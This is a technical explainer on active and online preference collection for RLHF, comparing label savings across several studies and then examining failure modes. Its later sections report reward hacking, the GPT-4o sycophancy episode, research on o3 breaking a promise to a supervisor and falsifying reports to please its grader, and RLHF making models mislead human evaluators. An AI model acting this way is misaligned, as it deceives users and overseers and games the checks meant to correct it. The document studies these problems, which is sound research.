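In the earlier example with four candidates, A has an estimated score of 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.3, B has 0.9 with 0.2, and C has 0.2 with 1.0. If the errors are independent, B gets 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.9 and C gets 0.2 + 2 × 1.3 = 2.8, so the algorithm compares A with C. Once annotators have shown that C is worse, the algorithm compares A with B. These two responses are both close to the best, so their score gap is small and each label is informative.

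For scores from −B to B that are weighted sums of d features, Zhang and colleagues prove that regret is at most about

d × √(B × T) + d² × B² × exp(4B)

The exponential no longer multiplies √T, so it matters less as labels accumulate, though it can take a very long time to become unimportant. With ten features, the first term overtakes the second after roughly 300,000 labels if B = 1, and after about 3 × 10²¹ labels if B = 5. The proof assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that there is no KL penalty, and that the true scoring rule is among the candidates. The algorithm must also search exactly over every response and every plausible scoring rule in each round, which isn't feasible for a language model.

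### Does the push help real language models?

The two papers that compare XPO with ordinary DPO both trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds. A preference or reward model supplied every label. These are the results after the last round:

| Study | Test | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 27.3% | 29.4% | – |
| Xie and colleagues | Arena-Hard | 24.9% | 27.2% | – |
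| Chen and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 36.1% | 38.2% | 40.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | New prompts, same judge as in training | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |

Xie and colleagues warn that retraining with a different random seed can change these chat scores by 3 to 4 points, which is more than XPO's lead over DPO in either study. A small real benefit is more plausible because XPO gained about 2 points on AlpacaEval 2 in both studies, even though each study used a different model to label the pairs. On school mathematics, the model scored 73.5% before training, 76.0% after XPO and 72.9% after DPO.

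Chen and colleagues describe SE-POPO's advantage as large, but it leads DPO by only 1 point on the test they argue is most relevant. In that test, the same judge supplies the training labels and the final verdicts, because developers would normally use the same kind of annotator for both. Across nine academic benchmarks, SE-POPO was best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two.

Three rounds are also a weak test of methods designed to find rare responses over thousands of updates. Average win rates can't show whether the trained policies wrote anything that ordinary sampling would have missed. A model could gain 2 points by writing familiar answers slightly better and still be unable to produce the response in the opening example.

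Pushing the model to explore may also have made its answers longer. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, answers from XPO and SE-POPO were about 4% longer than those from DPO. They attribute this to the added terms, which lower the probability of responses the model has already sampled and so favour longer ones. SE-POPO's full bonus has another term that should counteract this, but Chen and colleagues left it out because calculating it requires sampling new responses throughout training, which they found too slow.

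## How many labels does active collection save?

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues projected that their system's tenfold saving in labels over offline RLHF would grow to a thousandfold. In April, Oh, Lee and colleagues found in *Random Is Hard to Beat* that choosing pairs actively was usually no better than choosing them at random. These results can both be right, because the tenfold figure compares active online collection with offline collection, while Oh and colleagues compared active and random selection within online training.

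### The DeepMind experiment

Asghari and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. Their prompts covered writing, coding, mathematics, science and other topics, with 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning the algorithms and 1,000 for the final test. The simulated annotator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. It scored both responses and then drew a winner at random using the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it sometimes picked the lower-scoring one, as people do. They also used this annotator to measure the win rate against the starting model.

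| Algorithm | Model that writes the responses | Pair that gets the label | When training happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two random responses | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | The policy from the previous round | Two random responses | From scratch, after every 25,600 labels |
| Online | The current policy | Two of sixteen responses, at random | After every 64 labels |
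| Information-directed exploration | The current policy | The two of sixteen whose result the reward ensemble disagrees about most | After every 64 labels |

One step of online training works like this:

1. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts, and the annotator compares two per prompt.
2. The reward model learns from the 64 choices.
3. The policy trains on each labelled pair, and on the pair that the updated reward model scores highest and lowest.
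4. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of another 64 prompts, which get no labels. It trains on the best and worst of these, and on the second best and second worst.

Only a quarter of the pairs that train the policy have a label, and even for those the reward model's estimate determines the update. The researchers also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, as DPO does. The best version they found improved somewhat on offline RLHF but did clearly worse than online training with a reward model.

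All four algorithms penalize the policy for moving away from a running average of its own recent parameters, rather than from a fixed reference policy. This slows changes to the policy without limiting how far it can eventually move.

### The constant that prevented a collapse

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while, and then their win rate collapsed. Keeping an earlier version of the policy or training more slowly avoided the worst of this, but both remedies gave a lower win rate. Asghari and colleagues instead added a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every push:

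push = estimated chance of winning − ½ + constant

If the constant were 0.02, the pushes of +0.38 and −0.38 in the earlier example would become +0.40 and −0.36. Two equally good responses would each get a push of +0.02 instead of none.

The paper doesn't give the constant's size or explain why it works. One plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a poor response raises the probability of other text, including text nobody has judged. The constant would return a little of that probability to responses the model actually writes.

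### Where the tenfold gain comes from

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. At the rate de Langis and colleagues paid, $3 for ten pairs, 20,000 labels would cost $6,000 and 200,000 would cost $60,000. The saving doesn't seem to require generating more text. By a rough count, the active system generates 640,000 responses while collecting 20,000 labels, and offline RLHF generates 800,000 while using 200,000.

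The total gain is the gain from updating online multiplied by the gain from choosing pairs. For example, if plain online training had needed 50,000 labels to reach the same win rate, updating online would account for a factor of 4 and choosing pairs for a factor of 2.5. The paper plots the plain online and periodic runs but gives no label counts for them, so the actual factors aren't available. Both runs did much better than offline RLHF but fell short of the method that also chooses pairs, as The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the paper, also notes. Choosing pairs therefore contributed to the total gain, but by less than a factor of ten, because some of the gain came from updating online.

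Even the split in the plot is not clean, because the online and offline algorithms differ in more than the freshness of their responses. The online algorithm also has the affirmative nudge, and its policy trains on pairs with a wide gap in estimated score, whereas the offline policy trains on random pairs. These differences may account for some of the apparent benefit of fresh labels. The researchers did tune each algorithm separately, which makes it less likely that they missed an easy improvement to the offline one.

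The step from online to active training is better controlled. The active system uses a larger network to turn the backbone's output into a score, but Asghari and colleagues report that a larger one didn't help the other algorithms. The chosen pair trains both the policy and the reward model, though, so the experiment can't show which benefits more.

The count of 20,000 also excludes the labels used while developing the algorithm. A simulated annotator can supply these without human work. With human annotators, developers can reuse an offline dataset for many experiments, but each new version of an online algorithm produces different responses that need new labels. Testing ten versions at 20,000 labels each would take 200,000 labels.

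### The thousandfold projection

To project the gain, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are fitted separately for each algorithm. The part after the minus sign is the loss rate, the chance that the annotator prefers the starting model's response. The loss rate is 50% when n equals a, and b sets how fast it falls.

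The gain at n active labels is m/n, where m is the number of offline labels that gives the same win rate. Setting the two loss rates equal gives

(m/a_offline)^(−b_offline) = (n/a_active)^(−b_active)

so m grows in proportion to n^r, where r = b_active/b_offline, and the gain grows in proportion to n^(r − 1). Between 20,000 and a million labels, n increases 50-fold and the projected gain increases 100-fold, from 10 to 1,000. That requires

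50^(r − 1) = 100, so r = 1 + ln 100 / ln 50 ≈ 2.2

The active system's exponent must therefore be about 2.2 times the offline system's. If ten times as many labels cut the offline system's loss rate by a quarter, they would cut the active system's by almost half.

The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. If the gain is tenfold at 20,000 labels, these are the gains at a million:

| Ratio of exponents | Gain at a million labels |
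|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 2.2 (implied by the projection) | about 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 3,500 |

The study didn't have enough data to test the larger gains. It had 200,000 training prompts and collected one label for each. The comparison uses a million active labels, five times as many as the study could have collected, and a billion offline labels, 5,000 times as many. Any gain much above tenfold depends on extrapolating the offline curve, because the active system matched the performance at the end of that curve with 20,000 labels.

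Running the same arithmetic backwards gives a gain of 1, meaning no saving, at about 2,800 labels. The projection therefore assumes that the gain grew from 1 to 10 between about 2,800 and 20,000 labels and will keep growing at that rate.

The formula must also fail eventually, because it lets the win rate approach 100%. On some prompts, such as simple questions with one-word answers, the starting model's answer is already as good as any. If 5% of prompts are like this, the win rate can't exceed 97.5%. The formula could also underestimate the gain. If offline RLHF stopped improving at a win rate that active collection can pass, no number of offline labels would be enough to match active collection, and the gain would be infinite. Asghari and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ordinary RLHF improves very little with much more preference data.

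That flatness also means that the same improvement in quality can correspond to very different savings in labels, depending on the offline exponent. Suppose offline RLHF wins 70% of comparisons and an active system with the same number of labels wins 74%. To catch up, offline RLHF would need about 4 times as many labels if its exponent is 0.1, and about 17 times as many if it is 0.05.

### When random pairs did as well

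Oh and colleagues tested active selection with four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. They used six judges, ranging from a weak older reward model to GPT-5. They compared online DPO on randomly picked pairs with online DPO on pairs picked by Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which selects high-entropy prompts and then the pairs with the largest score gap.

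They compare random and active selection across 27 combinations of task, judge and model, averaging the win rate over three runs of each. Random selection had the higher average in 17 and active selection in 10. Many of the differences are well within the variation between runs, but with the GPT-5 judges, random selection had the higher average in all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points. The 7-billion-parameter model hardly improved when trained on actively chosen pairs, with win rates of 49% to 52% against its starting point, compared with 53% to 58% when trained on random pairs.

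Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. Oh and colleagues count this 20-fold overhead heavily against it. They are right when an AI judge supplies the labels, but the overhead matters less when people do. If the processor rents for $3 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents, less than half of what de Langis and colleagues paid for one label. For a developer with human annotators, the main objection is that the selection rule didn't improve the model.

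Active selection did help one fragile model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. When Gemma learned harmlessness from two of the weaker judges, random selection lowered its average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 10 and 12 points, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The random-selection averages combine runs that collapsed with runs that didn't. Active selection didn't reliably prevent such losses, however. On general instructions with a stronger reward model, Gemma lost 9 to 10 points on average under both methods. With the weakest judge, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed in at least one run under active selection but in none under random selection.

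### SEA and a later repeat

SEA, the system that Liu and colleagues built in 2024, gives the best evidence that choosing pairs can save labels on top of online training. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, with at most 50,000 labels. For each prompt:

1. The current policy writes twenty summaries.
2. Thompson sampling picks one summary, the favourite of one of twenty reward heads drawn at random.
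3. The system pairs that summary with the one whose result against it the heads disagree about most.
4. A strong reward model, standing in for the annotator, picks the winner, and the policy and the reward heads learn from the choice.

After the first 1,000 labels, SEA sends only about 70% of pairs to the annotator and labels the rest with its own reward heads. The policy is trained on all the labels, but the reward heads are trained only on the annotator's.

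SEA reached the same win rates as plain online DPO with between a fifth and a half of the labels. It did better at all three model sizes and with two other losses in place of DPO, although the improvement was largest with DPO. Self-labelling explains only part of the improvement. In a test on the smallest model, SEA without self-labelling still beat plain online DPO, and adding self-labelling helped further.

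Liu and colleagues also ran the rule that Oh and colleagues later tested. It saved many labels with the 1-billion-parameter model, but at 6.9 billion it did almost exactly as well as random selection. When GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as judge, the model trained with this rule learned quickly at first and then fell behind. So the two studies' results agree for the one rule they both tested. XPO, the exploration method described earlier, gave a small improvement at the smallest model size and none at the larger ones, though it did better with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

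In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) of RMIT University repeated the comparison on newer models. They trained three Llama and Qwen models on varied instructions and measured their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, whose judge played no part in the training. Their own method, also called AERO, chooses which prompts go to the annotator by checking whether the reward heads rank the same response first among twenty. If the heads' top choices are split, the annotator labels a pair. If they mostly agree, the system itself labels the pair whose winner it can predict with the most confidence. It also discards pairs in which both responses seem about equally likely to win.

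Their published results are enough to calculate a saving. The table shows the best score that plain online DPO reached at any of three checkpoints, and how many labels each active method had used at the first checkpoint where it matched or beat that score.

| Model | Best score with online DPO | Labels: online DPO | Labels: SEA | Labels: AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 40.5% | 38,400 | 9,300 | 6,600 |
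| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 12.9% | 64,000 | 27,300 | 6,800 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10.2% | 38,400 | 9,300 | 16,900 |

SEA's savings here are 4.1-fold, 2.3-fold and 4.1-fold, within the range Liu and colleagues reported. With the two Llama models, SEA needed a third as many training pairs, and the annotator labelled about 70% of those. AERO's savings range from 2.3-fold to 9.4-fold. These ratios are rough, because most checkpoints come from single runs and some scores differ by only a tenth of a point.

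AERO sends fewer than half of its prompts to the annotator, so it might have saved labels just by labelling the rest itself. To check, Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the annotator but chose them at random. In three runs with the smallest model, AERO had a higher average win rate than random selection at every number of labels. This is direct evidence that the choice of prompts for the annotator matters.

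### Why the results differ

| | Asghari and colleagues | Liu and colleagues (SEA) | Singhal and colleagues (AERO) | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Offline RLHF | Online DPO, random pairs | Online DPO, random pairs | Online DPO, random pairs |
| Selection rule | Most disagreement among reward heads | Thompson sampling, then most disagreement | Split votes, then as in SEA | High entropy, then largest implied gap |
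| Separate reward model | Yes, and it trains the policy | Yes, and it labels some pairs | Yes, and it labels over half of the pairs | No |
| Annotator | Simulated, with random choices | Reward model; GPT-4o-mini in one test | Reward model | Reward models and GPT-5 |
| Measure | Labels needed for equal win rate | Labels needed for equal win rate | Win rate for a given number of labels | Win rate and benchmark accuracy after equal training |
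| Result | More than 10-fold saving | 2- to 5-fold saving | About 2- to 9-fold saving | No consistent advantage |

The baseline explains much of the difference between the first column and the others. A developer who already trains online shouldn't expect a tenfold saving in labels from adding active selection. SEA's 2- to 5-fold savings are a better guide, and Asghari and colleagues give the same range for the gains in earlier work on active exploration.

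The remaining disagreement is that one study found no savings over online DPO while others did. The selection rule is the most likely explanation, because SEA beat Muldrew and colleagues' rule when Liu and colleagues ran both in the same system. Oh and colleagues call that rule uncertainty-based, but its second step picks the pairs whose winner the model is most confident about. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) notes that the rule was designed for a model fresh from pretraining and a very small set of labels, where pairs with a large gap can change the model more. Oh and colleagues' models had already been through supervised fine-tuning. The GPT-4o-mini test fits this explanation, since the rule led early and then lost its lead.

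The reward model probably also matters. In the three systems that saved labels, one label can improve a reward model that then supervises many other pairs. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the policy trained only on the labelled pairs, so each pair had to be both informative and a good training example. Asghari and colleagues' attempts without a reward model failed, which also suggests that the reward model matters, although those attempts don't isolate the effect on pair selection.

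Oh and colleagues argue instead that modern models learn so much in pretraining, and their own responses are so informative, that any sample of those responses is good enough. This fits the finding that the shared rule's advantage shrinks in larger models. But SEA kept its advantage over online DPO with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is larger and more capable than most of the models Oh and colleagues used. They acknowledge that they tested only one rule and no model above 7 billion parameters.

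The choice of measure can also make consistent results look contradictory. A lead of one or two points in win rate after equal training may look negligible, yet amount to a large saving in labels if the baseline has almost stopped improving. In the GPT-5 comparisons, the rule was behind the baseline, so it had no lead that could amount to such a saving.

### No test yet with human annotators

None of these four studies collected new human labels during training, and there seems to be no published experiment in which people labelled actively chosen pairs while a language model trained on them. The usual reason is cost. Lin and colleagues say they labelled new responses with a reward model trained on existing human choices because having people label them in every round would have been too expensive.

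Simulated annotators may make active selection look better than it would be with people. The reward models in the SEA and AERO experiments always pick the response they score higher, so a single label shows which response that is, even when the scores are close. If one response is better by 0.2 under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose it only 55% of the time, and identifying it with 95% reliability would take a majority vote over about 270 labels. Rules that seek out close pairs therefore lose more from human noise than random selection does. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that their annotator lacks this randomness. AERO's filter for coin flips might help, but their experiments didn't include the noise needed to test that.

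Asghari and colleagues' simulator does choose at random, and they argue that its preferences are complex enough for the results to carry over to people because it is built on a much larger model than the one in training. Their setup addresses the objection about close pairs but not the others. The simulated annotator doesn't get tired, stop reading before the end or disagree with other annotators, and it returns each batch of 64 labels immediately.

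The closest evidence from human choices comes from Melo and colleagues, who needed 33% fewer labels on Reddit summaries. They used existing labels and did not train a policy. This 1.5-fold saving is well below the figures from simulated annotators, though the task and method also differ.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection on TikTok, people labeled actively chosen examples, but they classified single posts rather than comparing responses. A language model had already filtered the posts for relevance, and two well-known selection rules then did worse than random selection. The study attributes this to the filtered posts being too similar for the rules to find useful variety. Responses sampled from one policy may also be too similar.

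A little evidence suggests that human judges would at least agree with automated ones about which finished model is better. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) tests a different way of saving labels, in which a small probe of the model's internal activity supplies most of them. Four annotators made 250 comparisons for each of six pairings of models, and the human and automated results favored the same model in every pairing. However, the annotators judged the models after training, so their choices didn't affect it.

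## What goes wrong when a model learns from feedback on its own answers?

When annotators label a model's own responses, they can judge only the kinds of text it still writes, and training strengthens any habits they happen to like. Fresh labels correct some of the resulting problems, but not those caused by the labels themselves.

### Responses that the reward model overrates

Training favours responses with high estimated scores, and some estimates are high only because they are wrong. If a prompt has a hundred equally good responses and the reward model's typical error on each is 1 point, the highest estimate will be about 2.5 points too high on average. A policy that learns to write such responses is over-optimising, meaning its estimated score rises while the true quality of its responses falls.

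Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a "gold" reward model in place of people. Other reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers optimised against those. With reinforcement learning, the true gain followed a simple curve:

gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are fitted constants. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain peaks at a divergence of about 20 and falls to zero at about 148. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits DPO and similar algorithms. It is less clear how the curve changes with the number of labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the size of the dataset but found no explicit law for its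 effect.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether collecting new labels in every round prevents overoptimisation. In each of four rounds, a 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model labelled them in place of human annotators. A much smaller reward model learned from the labels and guided the next round of training. In the first round, the true score, given by the larger reward model, fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences if each round restarted from the original model.

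Having more labels explains only part of this. Pooling the labels from all four rounds worked best, but using only the latest 1,000 also prevented the collapse, so fresh labels helped even when the number used was the same as in the first round. The improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Within each round, the reward model's scores still drifted from the true ones as the policy moved away from the newly labelled responses.

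Continuing from the previous round's policy worked much worse than restarting. The average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, because the policy had lost too much of its variety to recover. Online collection could have the same problem because it never restarts, although smaller steps between labels may limit the damage. Frequent labels alone weren't enough in the DeepMind experiment, where win rates collapsed until Asghari and colleagues added their constant.

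New labels can also fail because the reward model is too simple to fit them. Suppose the reward model in the earlier length example can only fit a straight line relating reward to length. Once the policy writes long answers, labels on answers of 300 and 400 words reverse the line's slope, and the shortest answers get the highest reward. Pooling all the labels still gives a straight line, which cannot peak at 200 words, the length people like best.

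*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that ordinary training ignores how the policy's current responses will change the later reward model, so the policy exploits errors that retraining then reinforces. In the paper's small simulations, this collapse was most likely when the reward model couldn't represent the true scores. The proposed remedy lowers a response's reward if the reward model currently overrates it and training on it would change its score a lot.

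They tested this on a one-billion-parameter Llama model with a simulated annotator. When the correction used the annotator's true preferences, the resulting model won 63% of its non-tied comparisons with a model trained the standard way. A developer wouldn't have those preferences for every candidate, so a practical version estimates the error from how the reward model's scores changed in its latest update. That version won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374, a small advantage. They also trained only the last layer of the reward model, which may have made it unusually prone to this failure.

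Correcting a reward model's known errors may lead the policy to new ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling model against a reward model fitted to psychologists' preferences. They listed the bad habits this reward model encouraged, built about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply had none of them, and retrained the reward model on these and its original 30,000 pairs. The next policy's replies still improved and then got worse, and most of its bad habits were new. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs didn't reveal the problem, since it was almost the same for the old and new reward models (78.5% and 78.6%).

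No psychologist labelled the corrective pairs. The old reward model's scores helped select the preferred replies, so the new reward model may have inherited some of the old one's errors. The experiment therefore shows the limits of one automatic correction, not of continual human labelling.

Baldo and colleagues' own remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties while the policy trains. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses and can add one habit to a list of those that the reward model seems to encourage. Another model checks every response against the list and deducts 0.5 points for each habit it finds. These are the scores on separate benchmarks:

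| Task | Reward model alone: best, then final | With penalties: best, then final |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69, then 3.37 | 3.92, then 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9, then 54.8 | 62.1, then 60.5 |

The penalties delayed and reduced the decline but didn't remove it. The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize, but Dynalize also had a clear advantage with a different judge.

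### When people like the wrong thing

A label can accurately record what someone liked and still teach the model harmful behaviour. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

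The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes involved the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

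A small change in the weight of a reward can have a large effect. OpenAI didn't publish its reward weights, but suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering reply 3 points higher. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the candid reply leads by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. If they count for 30%, it trails by 0.2. With β = 0.05, the best policy raises the odds of the candid reply by a factor of 55 in the first case and lowers them by the same factor in the second.

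More feedback of the same kind wouldn't have corrected the problem, because the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Before release, OpenAI tested the update on a small group and looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. These tests relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward, so they were poorly suited to finding the reward's flaws. The other evaluations also looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers said the model felt slightly off.

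OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, give hands-on testing more weight, try some models on volunteers first, and base feedback more on long-term satisfaction. The last step addresses the cause most directly, but it conflicts with updating a model every few hours because long-term satisfaction takes longer to measure. OpenAI doesn't report an experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes to the model.

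### Pleasing the grader

A model can give good answers because it has learned what people want, or because it has learned what its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what people want, the model's responses look the same either way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) call the second tendency reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

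Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The disagreement matters because a model trained only on documents about what the grader prefers might generalize that preference to everyone else.

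Both copies then took a coding test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although they needed it to finish. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often each copy broke the promise, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in one reinforcement-learning run:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
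|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The pattern also appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports. Later versions sided more with the grader on average in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, though the trend was weak on some tests. Their response to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and the leadership, changed much less, so it is less likely that later versions had simply become better at learning from the documents.

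None of this work tested human feedback. The invented documents described an automatic grader for code, the versions of o3 had received no safety training, and all the evidence of growth during training comes from a single run. Højmark and colleagues warn that the tendency may depend on the setting, so a model could seek reward when coding but not in conversation. Preference training could in principle produce the same tendency, since a policy that predicts what annotators will choose also earns high scores. No one has tested whether it does, or whether collecting labels online makes this more or less likely.

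If a model does learn to seek reward, better pair selection won't necessarily expose it. A policy that aims to help and one that aims for approval would write the same responses and earn the same labels, and nothing in those responses would make a reward model uncertain. Højmark and colleagues recommend checking for reward-seeking throughout training by testing whether a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about the grader.

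### Pairs that people judge badly

Active selection may send annotators the pairs they are worst at judging, as Xing's model of attention suggested. The evidence is indirect, because there seem to be no published comparisons of annotators' error rates on actively selected and random pairs.

Disagreement is common even without active selection. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found it on about 39% of pairs in a dataset of 10,000. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a test in which trained experts and members of the public gave the same verdict on 70% of 209 pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining 25.5%, one group saw a difference in quality and the other saw none. Selecting close pairs would probably turn up more of these cases.

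Persuasive mistakes are a more serious problem. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a reading test and by 18.3% on programming problems. The participants judged single answers instead of pairs, but the result suggests that labels on difficult subjects can become less reliable as training goes on.

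Asking several people to label the same pair helps only if their mistakes are mostly random. If each person has a 60% chance of picking the better response, a majority of nine picks it 73% of the time. If a persuasive error lowers each person's chance to 40%, a majority of nine picks it only 27% of the time, so the extra labels make the worse response look more certain to be the better one.

A developer can instead choose who labels each pair. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes models in which every annotator has a reliability, k, that multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. As with attention in Xing's model, the information in a label depends on the square of this number. For two responses with nearly equal scores, an annotator with k = 2 provides 16 times as much information as one with k = 0.5, which could justify paying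 an expert much more. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) lists knowledge, motivation, pay and concentration among the factors that can change an annotator's reliability. It also notes that a constant stream of similar questions can annoy annotators, which could happen if an active system keeps selecting questions about contracts.

Annotators could also decline to answer. "I can't tell" is evidence only about the annotator, so treating it as a tie would wrongly train the reward model to predict a score gap of zero. The system also has to record that the person declined, or the reward model will stay uncertain and the selection rule will keep sending out the same kind of pair. If these pairs were dropped, training wouldn't correct mistakes that annotators can't detect, so an expert should see at least some of them. Annotators may also answer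 when they have no real preference, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests using their inconsistency as a warning sign.

An AI assistant can help by pointing out possible errors and leaving the choice to the person. In Xing's example, a subtle error makes response B worse than A by 4 points, but people choose A only 60% of the time. If an assistant raised their attention from 0.1 to 0.5, they would choose A 88% of the time, and each label would carry about 11 times as much information about the true gap between the responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* provides some evidence for this approach, since it found that AI judges labelled pairs better when they also received a written description of the preference in question. But an assistant that misses the same errors as the policy would only make people more confident in a bad label.

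### When the responses become alike

RLHF can remove most of a model's variety even when people only slightly prefer one kind of answer. Suppose the reference policy writes two kinds of answer equally often, and one kind scores 0.2 points higher. With β = 1, the best policy writes the better kind 55% of the time. With β = 0.05, it does so 98% of the time. Raising β preserves more variety, but *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that it also keeps the policy close to a reference model whose answers people like less.

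Chance can narrow a model's responses too. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares training on a model's own samples to drawing balls from an urn and adding more of whichever colours come up, so an early run of red makes red more likely from then on. The paper concerns tasks where a program can check the answers and every correct answer earns a reward. Comparing responses should weaken the effect, because the basic rule described at the start doesn't push the model towards either of two equally good responses.

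Baldo and colleagues measured how narrow a policy's answers can become when it trains against a fixed reward model. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. By the end of the creative-writing run, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The model's reasoning also became repetitive, although the reward model never scored it. The share of reasoning that named the Reddit forum where the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

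Annotators who see one pair of replies at a time have little chance to notice repetition across replies. A single reply that begins with "Okay" is fine, and they don't know that most of the others do too. Showing the reward model earlier replies from the same conversation didn't solve this, since Baldo and colleagues found the same decline in quality when they trained on several turns at once.

As a habit spreads, annotators also see fewer pairs in which only one answer has it, so their choices provide less evidence of whether they like it. If 98% of stories contain "galactic", two random stories will differ in whether they use the word only 4% of the time. A set of sixteen stories has a 28% chance of including at least one without the word, so active selection from that set could find a useful pair more often. Pairing each new story with one from an older model that used the word 1% of the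 time would give a useful pair 97% of the time.

This is the case for mixing in other models' responses. *DIVE* (2025), a method for repeated self-training, notes that preference learning's effect on variety builds up from round to round. To counter this, it samples more responses to each question and keeps those from all earlier rounds as candidates. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) studied groups of models over repeated rounds of self-training, without preference labels. The best number of different models kept increasing beyond ten rounds, which suggests that variety becomes more valuable as training continues.

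Using responses from other models also has drawbacks. The policy may learn the other models' style instead of what makes an answer good, as Curci and colleagues found. Each label on a pair that includes such responses also gives the developer less information about differences among the policy's own responses. A better reward model can't restore variety unless the policy still sometimes generates the alternatives. If it never does, the developer has to train the policy directly on the other responses or go back to an earlier version, as Wolf and colleagues did at the start of each round in their most reliable method.
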